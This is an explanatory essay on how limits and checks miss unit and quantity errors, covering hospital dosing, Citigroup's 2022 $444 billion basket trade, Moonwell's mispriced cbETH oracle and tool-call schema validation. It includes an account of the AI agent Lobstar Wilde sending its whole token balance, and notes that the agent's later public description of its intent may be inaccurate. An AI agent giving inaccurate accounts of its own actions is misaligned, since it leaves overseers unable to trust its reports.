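The limit could be on the total dose or on the dose per kilogram, and each would miss some errors. Suppose a hospital blocks any single dose of Septra above 1,600 mg, or ten tablets. That limit would have stopped the boy's 6,160 mg dose and would interrupt few doctors. But suppose an 8-kilogram infant needs 40 mg, and a doctor makes the same unit mistake and orders 40 mg/kg. The total would be 320 mg, which is eight times the correct dose but well under the limit. A second limit of 20 mg/kg would block both orders.

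The limit per kilogram also depends on the weight in the patient's record, which can be wrong. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a child with a skin infection who weighed 25 pounds, which a triage nurse entered as 25 kilograms. The child received four doses that were too large before the mother, a medical student, asked for a recalculation. The corrected dose was 113 mg, or about 10 mg/kg. At the same rate, the recorded weight would give 250 mg. Software checking that dose would divide 250 by 25 and find the intended 10 mg/kg, although the child would be getting about 22 mg/kg. The check would miss the error even with a correct safe range, because it uses the wrong weight. Comparing the recorded weight with the child's age, or weighing the child again, would be a better test.

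Some patients need unusual doses, so a hospital also has to decide what happens when a doctor wants to exceed a limit. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a system for children's prescriptions that makes the doctor type an out-of-range value a second time. Its designers wanted something more demanding than an "OK" button, and they chose retyping over asking for a reason because a doctor with a good reason for a high dose can still mistype it. Retyping should catch a stray zero, but it might not have caught the UCSF error, because the doctor meant to enter 160 and could have typed it again without noticing a problem. Making the doctor type the total dose, 6,160 mg or 38½ tablets, would have been a better safeguard.

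Limits that interrupt doctors can also add to alert fatigue. PSNet's primer recommends removing trivial alerts, ranking the rest by severity and interrupting clinicians only for severe ones. A Veterans Affairs program based on these principles reduced alerts by a small but meaningful amount. However, software developers have been reluctant to remove warnings because they fear a court will hold them liable if a patient is harmed without one. The benefits of dosing alerts can also be modest. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* cites a US hospital where alerts for psychiatric drugs reduced the rate of tenfold dosing errors from 5% to 3%.

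Changing the ordering screen could prevent some errors without adding alerts. The software could require doctors to choose the unit each time, or display the number of tablets beside the dose as they type. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter contrasts medical software with the cockpit of the Boeing 777, which pilots tested for thousands of hours while engineers watched from behind them. Similar tests with doctors might have revealed that they type total doses into a field set to mg/kg. Wachter does not want hospitals to return to paper, and thinks patients are far safer with computers.

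The same kinds of error still occur. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* (2026), a national survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent described a mix-up between milligrams and milliliters of an opioid, and another reported that the system allowed dangerously high doses for newborns.

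## Citigroup's $444 billion basket: limits on single orders, an error in the total

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created orders to sell $444 billion of them. The bank's software had a limit on the order for each company's shares that no trader could override, but no such limit on the total. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes, and the selloff briefly wiped €300 billion off European shares, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*.

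Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup subsidiary and fined it a total of £61.6 million in 2024. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the trade minute by minute. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier incidents and warnings.

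### A value field that repeated the trader's number

The trade was a hedge. A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, contracts whose value follows share prices around the world. Citigroup would lose money on the futures it bought if those prices fell, so the trader planned to sell shares in the same companies, starting with $58 million of the European ones. Traders do this with a basket, a single instruction that creates an order for each company in an index. It was a public holiday in Britain, and a spreadsheet tool for working out baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the trade directly into the desk's order management system, PTE.

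In PTE, a trader could enter the size of a basket as "Notional", the value in dollars, or "Quantity", the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into Quantity. One unit of the European index was worth $7,684.40, so the intended $58 million basket would have been about 7,500 units. The 58 million units were worth about $444 billion and produced orders for shares in 349 companies.

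The trader did check the size. A field called "Value at Benchmark" normally showed the quantity multiplied by the index's price at the previous day's close. The outside data feed that supplied the price was not working, and PTE used −1 in its place:

58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000

The trader was expecting 58 million, saw −58,000,000 and clicked "Execute". *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary on the two notices by the law firm Linklaters, suggests the minus sign was easy to overlook. It may even have looked natural on an order to sell.

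Programmers often use −1 to mark a missing number when the real value can't be negative, as with the price of a share index. This is safe only if the software checks for the marker before calculating with it. In a multiplication, 1 and −1 are especially bad defaults because they leave the other number unchanged, except perhaps for its sign. Any trader who typed a dollar value into the Quantity field that morning would have seen the same figure in the field meant to check it. A default of zero would have produced a value of zero, giving the trader a reason to look again.

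The trader checked only the benchmark value. Several other fields on the same screen correctly showed the basket's full value, and the Quantity box next to the benchmark value contained 58,000,000, thousands of times the number of units the trade needed.

### Limits on each order and on the basket

PTE checked the orders against several limits before sending them on. The firm called a limit a hard block if traders could not override it and a soft block if they could.

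| Limit | Applied to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Each order | Hard |
| 200 million shares | Each order | Hard |
| $50 million | Each order | Soft |
| 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume | Each order | Soft |
| $100 million | Whole basket | Soft |

The 349 orders in the $444 billion basket averaged about $1.27 billion each, below the $2 billion limit. If the basket had been spread evenly across the companies, that limit would not have stopped any of the orders. But the orders varied greatly in size, and 58 of them, worth $248 billion in total, broke one or both of the hard limits. PTE cancelled those. The other 291 averaged about $670 million each and went ahead.

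A limit on each order restricts the total only loosely. If each of 349 orders can be worth up to $2 billion, the basket can be worth up to $698 billion. To keep the basket below $4 billion with a limit on single orders alone, the firm would have had to set that limit at about $11.5 million, which would block many ordinary trades in a single large company. A limit on the basket only requires comparing the sum with $4 billion.

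The $2 billion limit was also too high to be effective, in the FCA's judgment. The error had multiplied every order by about 7,700, so the limit could catch only orders that should have been worth more than about $260,000, and the average intended order was about $166,000. Each of the 284 orders that eventually reached the bank's trading algorithm was worth more than $25 million. A hard limit of $25 million would have stopped all of them without anyone measuring the total, but it would also stop legitimate large orders.

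Citigroup already had a hard block on any order above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to exchanges or outside brokers, not those that went through the bank's own trading algorithms, as these did. According to the FCA, the same block would have cancelled every order in the basket. Like the $2 billion limit, it applied to one order at a time, but it compared each order with normal trading in that company's shares. A $300 million sale might be unremarkable for a giant company but exceed several days' trading in a small one. Limits on single items can therefore catch an error spread across a basket if each item is compared with a good enough reference.

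In May 2013, Citigroup introduced a hard limit on the value of a whole basket at its New York desk, but it never extended the limit to London. In May 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the London basket's value. Both regulators call this kind of limit the primary control against a mistyped trade size and conclude that it would have prevented the incident.

That conclusion depends on how the limit would have handled the missing price. If the limit had used the same default as the benchmark field, it would have compared −$58 million with $4 billion and allowed the basket. The existing $100 million soft block did trigger even though it had no value for the basket. A hard block that treated missing data the same way would have stopped the trade, along with any correct basket entered while the data were missing.

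### Hundreds of warnings about one mistake

At 08:56, PTE opened a window with 711 warning messages, 65 for hard blocks and the rest for soft ones. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken about 40 screens. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling, and chose to override the soft warnings.

The only warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." "Wave notional" was Citigroup's term for a basket's total value, so even a trader who scrolled down to the warning would not have learned from it that the basket was worth $444 billion.

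A trader could still have worked out that the total was wrong from two of the warnings about single orders. Many of these warnings were for orders above $50 million, and two such orders add up to more than $100 million, which is impossible in a $58 million basket. But PTE reported one typing error separately for hundreds of orders, so the list looked like a long series of minor problems.

PTE then displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The total was the right quantity to check, and it appeared before any order had reached the market. It was roughly 3,400 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK". This was the clearest failure of attention that morning, because the trader did not need to calculate anything or find a hidden line.

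The trader had some excuse for dismissing the warnings. The benchmark field had just appeared to confirm the size, and the desk's warnings were often uninformative. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a warning that mattered, and explained that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Like the UCSF staff who dismissed dose alerts, traders had learned that clicking through warnings was usually harmless. Linklaters suggests that the design of the window may itself have led traders to click through out of habit.

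Citigroup also had little idea how often traders overrode soft blocks. An internal audit in August 2020 found that nobody was monitoring whether traders in the region had good reasons for overriding them in PTE. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. A count of overrides could have shown managers beforehand that their soft blocks were stopping very little, though it would not have revealed the mistake in this basket.

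### What happened after the orders left PTE

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system. The FCA's figures trace the basket from there to the exchanges:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created in PTE | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
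| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. It divides each large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends those to the exchanges. Selling gradually limited the loss, because the bank had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion before the cancellation. It also hid from other traders how much Citigroup was trying to sell. An exchange that checks only the size of each incoming order may not flag any of them, because it receives only the small child orders.

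Even so, the bank sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. At that rate, it would have completed the intended trade in roughly 35 seconds. The MSCI index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold.

Four controls in CitiSmart suspended orders while the algorithm was running. One of them suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, because the start of the pandemic had made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On May 2 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. This was a failure of calibration, since price movement was a reasonable thing to measure and the FCA found that the old threshold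 would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales. But such a control cannot prevent the first sales, because it reacts to a price change that those sales may have caused.

People were also supposed to be monitoring the orders. Within six seconds of the orders arriving, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade. That desk mainly dealt with outside clients' orders. Its staff could see on their screen that all the orders came from one trader, but they did not report the alerts to anyone. They spent the next few minutes telephoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why European markets were falling.

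A separate risk team had less information because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that CitiSmart generated for the basket. Most of the basket's value therefore never appeared on the team's screens. The team also responded slowly, which made this measurement failure worse. It e-mailed about the remaining alerts at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

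### Earlier cases of looking at one order at a time

Citigroup had already lost money because staff could not see how orders were related. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares from another bank to Citigroup. The plan was to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares of one company simultaneously at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

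The desk that handled rejected orders saw the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders, and sent 2,000,000 shares to the closing auction in time. It did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Splitting the order satisfied the exchange's limit, but the error lay in the difference between the purchases and the sales, which should have been zero. The monitoring screen did not link the purchase to the sale, and the trader had not told the desk that they belonged together.

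Three years later, a software bug made Citigroup send about 600 orders a second for one stock, more than a million in all. The bug also switched off the control that should have detected duplicate orders. The staff watching the algorithm relied on notifications from that control, so they saw nothing wrong. The exchange, which could see the orders themselves, noticed the problem.

An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup tested the controls in each of its systems separately and never followed a trade through all of them. A test of PTE alone could confirm that the $2 billion limit worked. Testers would have had to enter a $444 billion basket and follow the part that PTE let through to discover that it could still reach the market.

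### How the trader found the error

At 09:07 the trader opened a different program, which showed the desk's net exposure, the value of shares that would gain or lose as much as the desk's overall position when prices moved. The trader expected the desk to be long by $1.075 billion after the client's trade, so it would profit if shares rose. Instead it was short by $800 million and would lose money if they rose. The short position was in European shares and growing rapidly.

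The trader realized that something was wrong, returned to PTE and found the mistake. Several attempts to cancel failed before one succeeded at 09:10:30.

The exposure figure revealed the error because it came from a different source than the benchmark value. The benchmark field had used the number the trader typed and a price that did not exist, while the exposure program measured the positions on the desk's books, including the shares the desk had actually sold. The trader also knew roughly what the exposure should be from the size of the client's trade, which the typing error had not affected. The figure had the wrong sign, so the error was detectable even without an exact comparison.

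This was partly luck. The PRA reports that the trader had opened the program to confirm that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. No alert prompted the check, and neither of the two teams assigned to monitor trades had contacted the trader. The measure could also reveal the error only after the bank had sold many shares. An estimate of the basket's exposure, shown before the trader clicked "Execute", could have revealed the error earlier if the estimate used a real price.

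Staff at Citigroup found another error in a similar way in April 2024. The bank had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*. Fintech News reports that an employee was working in a rarely used back-up screen that prefilled the amount field with 15 zeros, and failed to delete them. The prefilled zeros caused this error, whereas the default in PTE had hidden an existing one because it looked like the expected answer.

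A second employee, whose job was to check the payment, also missed the error. A third noticed a problem in the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted. Like the trading desk's exposure, the balances were totals that somebody already had reason to watch, and the error changed them. Citigroup told Fortune that other controls would have kept the money from leaving the bank. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, reports that the bank had 10 such near misses of at least $1 billion that year, down from 13 the year before.

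### The new limits

Citigroup changed its trading limits within eleven days of the 2022 incident:

| Control | On May 2 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the whole basket | None | $4 billion |
| Hard limit on each order's value | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Hard limit on each order's share of daily volume | None for these orders | 95% |
| Price movement that suspends trading in a stock | 15% | 5% |

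The basket and volume limits added missing measurements, and the other two changes adjusted existing ones. The basket limit matters even with the lower limit on single orders, because 349 orders of $250 million would still add up to $87 billion.

The new limits are meant for very large errors. The $4 billion basket limit is 69 times the $58 million that the trader intended to sell. If a trader added one extra zero, the basket would be worth $580 million, which is under that limit, and its average order of $1.7 million would be far below the limit for single orders. The $100 million soft block could still produce a warning, but that would help only if the trader read it. Comparing the basket with the client's trade would be a tighter check, because a hedge should not normally be larger than the exposure it offsets. This check would have flagged any basket above $1.075 billion, or a smaller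 one if the software counted only the European part of the exposure.

The legal requirement on trading firms was also written largely in terms of single orders. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the relevant chapter of the rules, requires limits on value and volume that keep unusually large orders from reaching an exchange. Linklaters concludes from the two notices that British regulators now expect hard limits on the value of a basket and on each order's value, share of daily volume and price.

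The European Securities and Markets Authority, or ESMA (2024), also responded to the crash by beginning a review of pre-trade controls across the EU. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust." The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, says that ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. According to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*, ESMA also expects firms to check orders cumulatively, so that splitting a large order does not get it past a limit.

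## Two cryptocurrency losses in 2026: a ratio read as a dollar price, and an AI agent's oversized transfer

On February 15, 2026, the lending service Moonwell began valuing a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, after a software change that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped write. A week later Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, tried to give a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of a token but sent all 52.4 million it held. Nobody had compared Moonwell's new price with the market before it took effect, and the agent's transfers had no size limit.

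### How Moonwell came to use the wrong price

Moonwell is a set of programs on several blockchains through which people lend and borrow cryptocurrency. Borrowers first deposit other tokens worth more than the loan as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too close to the size of the loan, anyone may repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral, usually at a small discount. This is called liquidation, and it protects lenders as long as the software has the right price. The price comes from an oracle, a tool that fetches outside data for use on a blockchain (Cryptonewz, 2026).

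The token was cbETH, which represents ether that its owners have deposited to earn rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get a price in dollars, the oracle had to multiply that ratio by the price of ether, which the published figures put at about $1,964:

1.12 ether per cbETH × $1,964 per ether ≈ $2,200 per cbETH

The new configuration left out the multiplication and used 1.12 as the dollar price. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate." That rate was accurate, so checking only the data feed would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was in the unit, as with Mars Climate Orbiter, and made the price too low by a factor of 1,964.

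Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. After the change, Moonwell valued the collateral at $11.20. A liquidator could repay about $11 of the loan and take all ten tokens. The borrower would still owe about $9,989, with no collateral left and little reason to repay. Moonwell would probably never recover that money, leaving it with bad debt.

Automated trading programs began doing this almost immediately and seized 1,096 cbETH in total. Other users borrowed cbETH itself, which the low price let them do with almost no collateral. Rekt News' *Moonwell*, an anonymous analysis of the incident, reports that $1.03 million of the $1.78 million of bad debt was in cbETH, more than in any other token. People who deposit cbETH rarely need to borrow more of it, so the users who exploited the low price to borrow it probably caused much of the bad debt.

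The borrowers who lost their collateral had a separate claim. MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026) reports that Moonwell put their losses at $2.68 million, the value of the cbETH seized minus the debt liquidators had repaid. Adding this figure to the bad debt would count some money twice. In the example, this method gives the borrower a loss of $21,989, but the borrower also keeps the $10,000 loan unless somebody collects it. Moonwell proposed to pay about $310,000 at once and the rest from future revenue. The plan still needed a vote, according to The Cryptonomist (2026).

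### What the reviewers and tests examined

The change began as pull request 578, a proposed set of edits to Moonwell's code. It was meant to install "wrapper" programs around the existing price feeds, so that Moonwell could collect some of the profit that traders make by reacting first to a new price. Rekt News gives the most detailed account of the checks it passed:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
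|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Whether the price was above zero | Passed |
| GitHub's Copilot, an AI reviewer | The four changed files | Four comments, none about the missing multiplication |
| Human code review | The proposed code | Approved |
| Governance vote | The proposal | 99.1% in favor |
| Monitoring by Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager | The price in use | Problem found within four minutes |

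The automated test compared the price only with zero, to catch negative prices. It would have accepted any positive price, whether $1.12, $2,200 or a billion dollars.

The reviewers could have found the error by reading the code and working out which unit each feed used. The trading-software developer Mikko Ohtamaa later gave Claude the same pull request and asked it which oracle address was wrong. His question revealed that there was an error and roughly where to look, so the exercise doesn't show whether a reviewer would have noticed it unprompted. Ohtamaa mainly criticized the testing. According to Rekt News, he found no test of whether prices were sensible, either before the change or in the running system.

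The vote added little protection unless voters inspected the resulting prices themselves. The accounts of the vote don't suggest that they did, and someone who votes for a change because developers have reviewed it is relying on that review, not adding a second one. The pharmacist at UCSF may have similarly relied on the doctor's order.

Anthias Labs noticed the discrepancy only after the proposal took effect at 6:01 p.m. UTC. It cut the limit on new cbETH borrowing to 0.01 tokens, which stopped people from taking out large cheap loans but did not stop liquidations of existing loans. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a mandatory waiting period that together took five days and, according to the post-mortem, could not be bypassed by anyone. Moonwell's compensation plan covers liquidations up to February 18.

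A waiting period gives users time to object to a harmful change before it takes effect. If the faulty proposal went through the same procedure, anyone could have used those days to run it on a copy of the blockchain and check the new prices. But once the error was live, the delay kept the faulty price in place. Moonwell could give its risk manager a narrow emergency power to restore the previous feed or suspend liquidations in one market. However, suspending liquidations while the collateral really is losing value leaves the lenders with the loss.

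### Claude's share of the blame

The code repository listed Claude as a co-author, and much of the early commentary blamed the loss on "vibe coding", in which people let an AI model write software and barely check the result. Cos, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, called it a "very low-level mistake" and pointed to Claude's involvement. Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin argued that AI is very good at persuading programmers that their code is good. Protos also reports that the human contributor's profile showed more than 1,000 commits, or saved changes, in the previous week. That averages one every ten minutes around the clock, which would leave little time to check each one.

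Pashov, the security auditor who publicized Claude's role, later softened his criticism. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* says he came to think even senior developers could have made the same mistake, though he still faulted the project for not testing rigorously enough. Ohtamaa also argued that a proper test would catch this kind of error, whoever wrote the code.

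Rekt News concludes that "the AI made the error", but its list of Claude's contributions doesn't support this because it omits the choice of price feed for cbETH. The list includes a correction to how the code validated numbers, a way to avoid installing the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import, and the test that the price was above zero. Claude may still have chosen the feed, since a co-author credit doesn't identify who wrote each line. The evidence better supports the criticism that Claude worked on the price test and improved its handling of negative numbers without checking what the price should be. The human reviewers and Copilot missed the same thing.

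### Checking a price against the market

The best time to check the price was before the change took effect. Installing the wrappers was not supposed to alter any price, so a simple test could have read the cbETH price from the old and new oracles at the same moment and required them to agree within 1%. The new price was 99.95% lower, so this test would have caught the error. Comparing the new price with an exchange price would have caught it too, and would also work for a new token that has no old oracle.

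A check on live prices is harder to design because the software has to distinguish errors from real market movements. Some errors are so large that almost any limit would catch them. In November 2025, Moonwell's oracle valued one wrsETH token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The software would have had to reject that price automatically, because even a team that responded in four minutes would have been too late.

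Small errors can also be expensive when borrowers are close to their limits. *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*, a discussion on the forum of the lending service Morpho, concerns a market that allowed loans of up to 94.5% of the collateral's value. A borrower with a loan at 93% could lose collateral if its price appeared to fall by 1.6%. In March 2025, the prices of cbETH and ether reached the market at slightly different times, which briefly distorted the ratio between them, and liquidators closed three positions. A check that accepts any price within 10% of the market price would miss such an error, while a 1% limit could halt trading whenever two accurate feeds update at different moments.

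The safeguard can itself introduce an error. In March 2026, a misconfigured price cap caused the lending service Aave to value wstETH, another token that represents ether and its rewards, 2.85% too low. This set off about $26 million in liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). The percentage error was much smaller than Moonwell's, but far more money depended on the price.

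Designers also have to decide what happens when the outside price is missing. Zellic's security audit finding *Feed price validation can be bypassed* describes an oracle that compares a manually entered price with two independent feeds. If nobody has configured either feed, the function skips the comparison and accepts the price. Citigroup's software similarly let a trader proceed when it could not calculate the value of a basket. Rejecting the price would be safer when someone is installing a new oracle, because the old one can usually stay in service while they fix the problem.

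An outside price is useful only if it is hard to manipulate. In August 2026 an attacker spent a reported $7 million buying MAMO, a thinly traded token that Moonwell accepted as collateral. This pushed up the token's market price, and the attacker borrowed almost $9 million of other tokens against the MAMO. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, reports that the attacker then sold the MAMO at an estimated loss of $3.8 million, which would leave a profit of roughly $5 million. Comparing the oracle with the market would not have helped if both followed the inflated price. Moonwell needed to estimate what the collateral would fetch if somebody sold all of it, and limit borrowing accordingly.

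### Lobstar Wilde's transfer

The programmer Nik Pash built the AI agent Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, software for running personal AI agents. He gave it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, a social media account and trading tools. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, Pash writes that strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who asked for money online.

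On February 22 somebody asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent 52,439,283 LOBSTAR.

According to Pash, the trouble began with a crash several hours earlier. The agent had produced a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The faulty call remained in the conversation, so the provider rejected every further request. OpenClaw normally has the agent save important facts to disk when a conversation approaches the model's length limit, but that step never ran because the session crashed for a different reason. Pash had to start a new session.

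The new session still had the agent's personality and notes, and it read records of old conversations and rediscovered the agent's habit of giving tokens to strangers. But it did not reconstruct what was in the wallet, and the agent had never written down that it already owned about 52 million LOBSTAR. The agent bought about $300 worth, checked the balance afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

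The agent needed to subtract:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

The balance after a purchase equals the number of tokens bought only if the wallet held none of that token beforehand. That may have been true when the agent began trading, but strangers had since given the wallet some. The record of the purchase would have given the number directly.

### A forgotten balance or a misplaced decimal

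ChainCatcher reports a competing explanation, that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens but the decimal point was misplaced by three digits. A commentator on X suggested that either the agent misread the token's decimal places or the transfer software misread the number's format. Such a mistake is plausible because programs often store token amounts as whole numbers of a smaller unit, as Stripe does with cents.

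The price of LOBSTAR also makes the intended number plausible. If $320 bought 52,439 tokens, the full transfer was worth about $320,000, which is within the range of published estimates. Anyone can get 52,439 by dividing the amount sent by 1,000, so the matching digits would be strong evidence only if someone had calculated that number from the market price at the time.

Pash's explanation better explains why the agent emptied its wallet of LOBSTAR. A decimal error would multiply the intended gift by 1,000 no matter how many tokens the wallet held, so it would be quite a coincidence if the result equaled the entire balance. The transfer software might have reduced a request for more tokens than the wallet held to whatever was available, but no report mentions this. The agent's habit of buying tokens before giving them away also explains why it would treat its whole balance as the tokens it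 had bought.

His account is not conclusive. Pash had access to the agent's records, but he benefited from the publicity, because trading in LOBSTAR paid fees into the wallet. He says it held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, acknowledges that the episode might have been a marketing stunt. It also quotes the agent as saying publicly that it had tried to send "four dollars", not 4 SOL. An agent's later description of its intent can be wrong, so the best evidence would be the sequence of tool calls, with the balance before the purchase, the number of tokens bought and the amount requested in the transfer.

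### What the agent gave away

Pash values the tokens at about $450,000, while ForkLog puts them at about $250,000. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold them all for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. The price later rose, and the same number of tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

The higher figures come from multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. That price may come from a small trade, and a sale of 52 million tokens can push it down sharply. The recipient got about $0.0008 per token, less than a tenth of the price implied by Pash's estimate. Moonwell had the same problem when it valued MAMO as collateral.

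### Limits on what an agent can send

Pash describes no spending limit or approval step, and Edge & Node criticizes agents that have live wallets and "no hard limits on transaction size." The provider's limit on tool name length was the only automatic check that stopped anything, and it stopped the session rather than the transfer.

Several simple limits would have separated the intended gift from the actual one:

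| Limit on each transfer | Gift worth $320 | Entire balance | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Allowed | Blocked | Price of the token |
| 10% of the wallet's LOBSTAR | Allowed, at about 0.1% | Blocked | Balance of the token |
| Number of LOBSTAR just bought | Allowed | Blocked | Record of the purchase |

The $1,000 limit would have blocked the transfer at any of the published values, including the $40,000 from the sale. It would have failed if it covered only SOL transfers, or if it treated a new token without a known price as worthless. A limit of $50,000, equal to what Pash had put in the wallet, would have blocked the transfer at the quoted price but allowed it at the $40,000 sale value.

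A limit on the share of a token's holdings that can be sent needs no price, which is useful for an obscure token. But if the wallet held no LOBSTAR and the agent bought $300 worth to give away, the limit would block this harmless gift because it would be 100% of the wallet's LOBSTAR. Measuring the share of the whole wallet would avoid this, but the software would need prices for everything in it. A limit on each transfer also needs a limit on the total, since an agent that sends 10% of its remaining tokens ten times gives away about 65% of what it started with.

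A rule limiting each gift to the tokens just bought fits this agent's habit most closely. It would keep a forgotten balance out of a gift, but Pash would need another rule for transfers that don't follow a purchase.

All of these limits would work whichever explanation is right, if applied to the amount the blockchain will actually transfer. If the agent correctly requested 52,439 tokens and the transfer software then multiplied the number by 1,000, a monitor that checked only the agent's request would have detected just an ordinary gift.

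Funding the wallet with only $50,000 also limited the possible loss, because an agent can't normally lose more than it has. But anyone can send tokens to a wallet, and the gift from strangers made this one worth several times as much without any decision by Pash. A spending limit would have stayed the same unless he changed it.

He could also have required human approval for large transfers. Documentation from Base, the blockchain on which Moonwell's cbETH loss occurred, describes this arrangement for agents that use Moonwell. The agent prepares the transactions, and the user approves them through a link. For Lobstar Wilde, approving every $300 gift would have been tedious and might have become automatic. If only transfers above $1,000 had needed approval, requests would have been rare enough to deserve attention. The approval screen would need to show that the gift was the wallet's entire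 balance of LOBSTAR and give its estimated value, because the value of 52,439,283 tokens of an unfamiliar currency is hard to judge from the number alone.

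## Tool-call validation: arguments of the right type with the wrong value or unit

A tool call can name a real tool, fill every required field with a value of the right type, and still be wrong. Many agent systems check each call against the tool's schema before running it. The check is fast and catches malformed calls, but most schemas describe only the form of an argument, such as "a whole number", not the quantity it stands for.

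### What a schema checks

*Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes a typical validator. It confirms that the tool exists, that the argument names match the tool's definition with no required ones missing, and that each value has the right data type. The validator in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) also compares a value with the permitted ones, if the schema lists them. Schemas can set numeric ranges too. For a refund tool, the rules might look like this:

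| Rule | Example of a call it rejects |
|---|---|
| The tool must exist | A call to "make_refund" when the tool is "create_refund" |
| The amount is required | A call with no amount |
| The amount is a whole number | "fifty dollars" |
| The currency is usd, eur or jpy | "dollars" |
| The amount is at least 1 | −5,000 |

Suppose the agent sends 5,000. If the tool counts in cents, the customer receives $50, and if it counts in dollars, $5,000. The call passes validation either way, because 5,000 is a whole number above 1. It would still pass if the schema set a maximum of 10,000, because the validator checks the number but not its unit. tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units* (2026) suggests that models default to the unit most common in their training data, such as dollars or seconds, though a tool may expect cents or milliseconds.

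A number can also end up in a field for a different kind of quantity. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, describe a benchmark tool call in which a user wanted "a five pound bag of rice". The tool had a field for the quantity of each item, and Qwen3-4B, a small model, entered 5 for the rice, which would order five bags instead of one. The benchmark's checker marked the call as wrong by comparing it with a correct answer, which a real shop would not have. The same model misspelled Serena Williams's first name in another call and entered 16 for the 17th century in a third. A check of data types would accept all three calls.

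Wrong values may be far more common than wrong types. *Agent Seer* (2026) sorted 360 records with faulty arguments by the worst fault in each, which was an inaccurate value in 223, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong argument name in 11. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) found that giving a model formal schemas reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls that made no sense for the task. Their pilot used one local model that never completed a task, so it is weak evidence about better agents.

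### Constraints that never reach the schema

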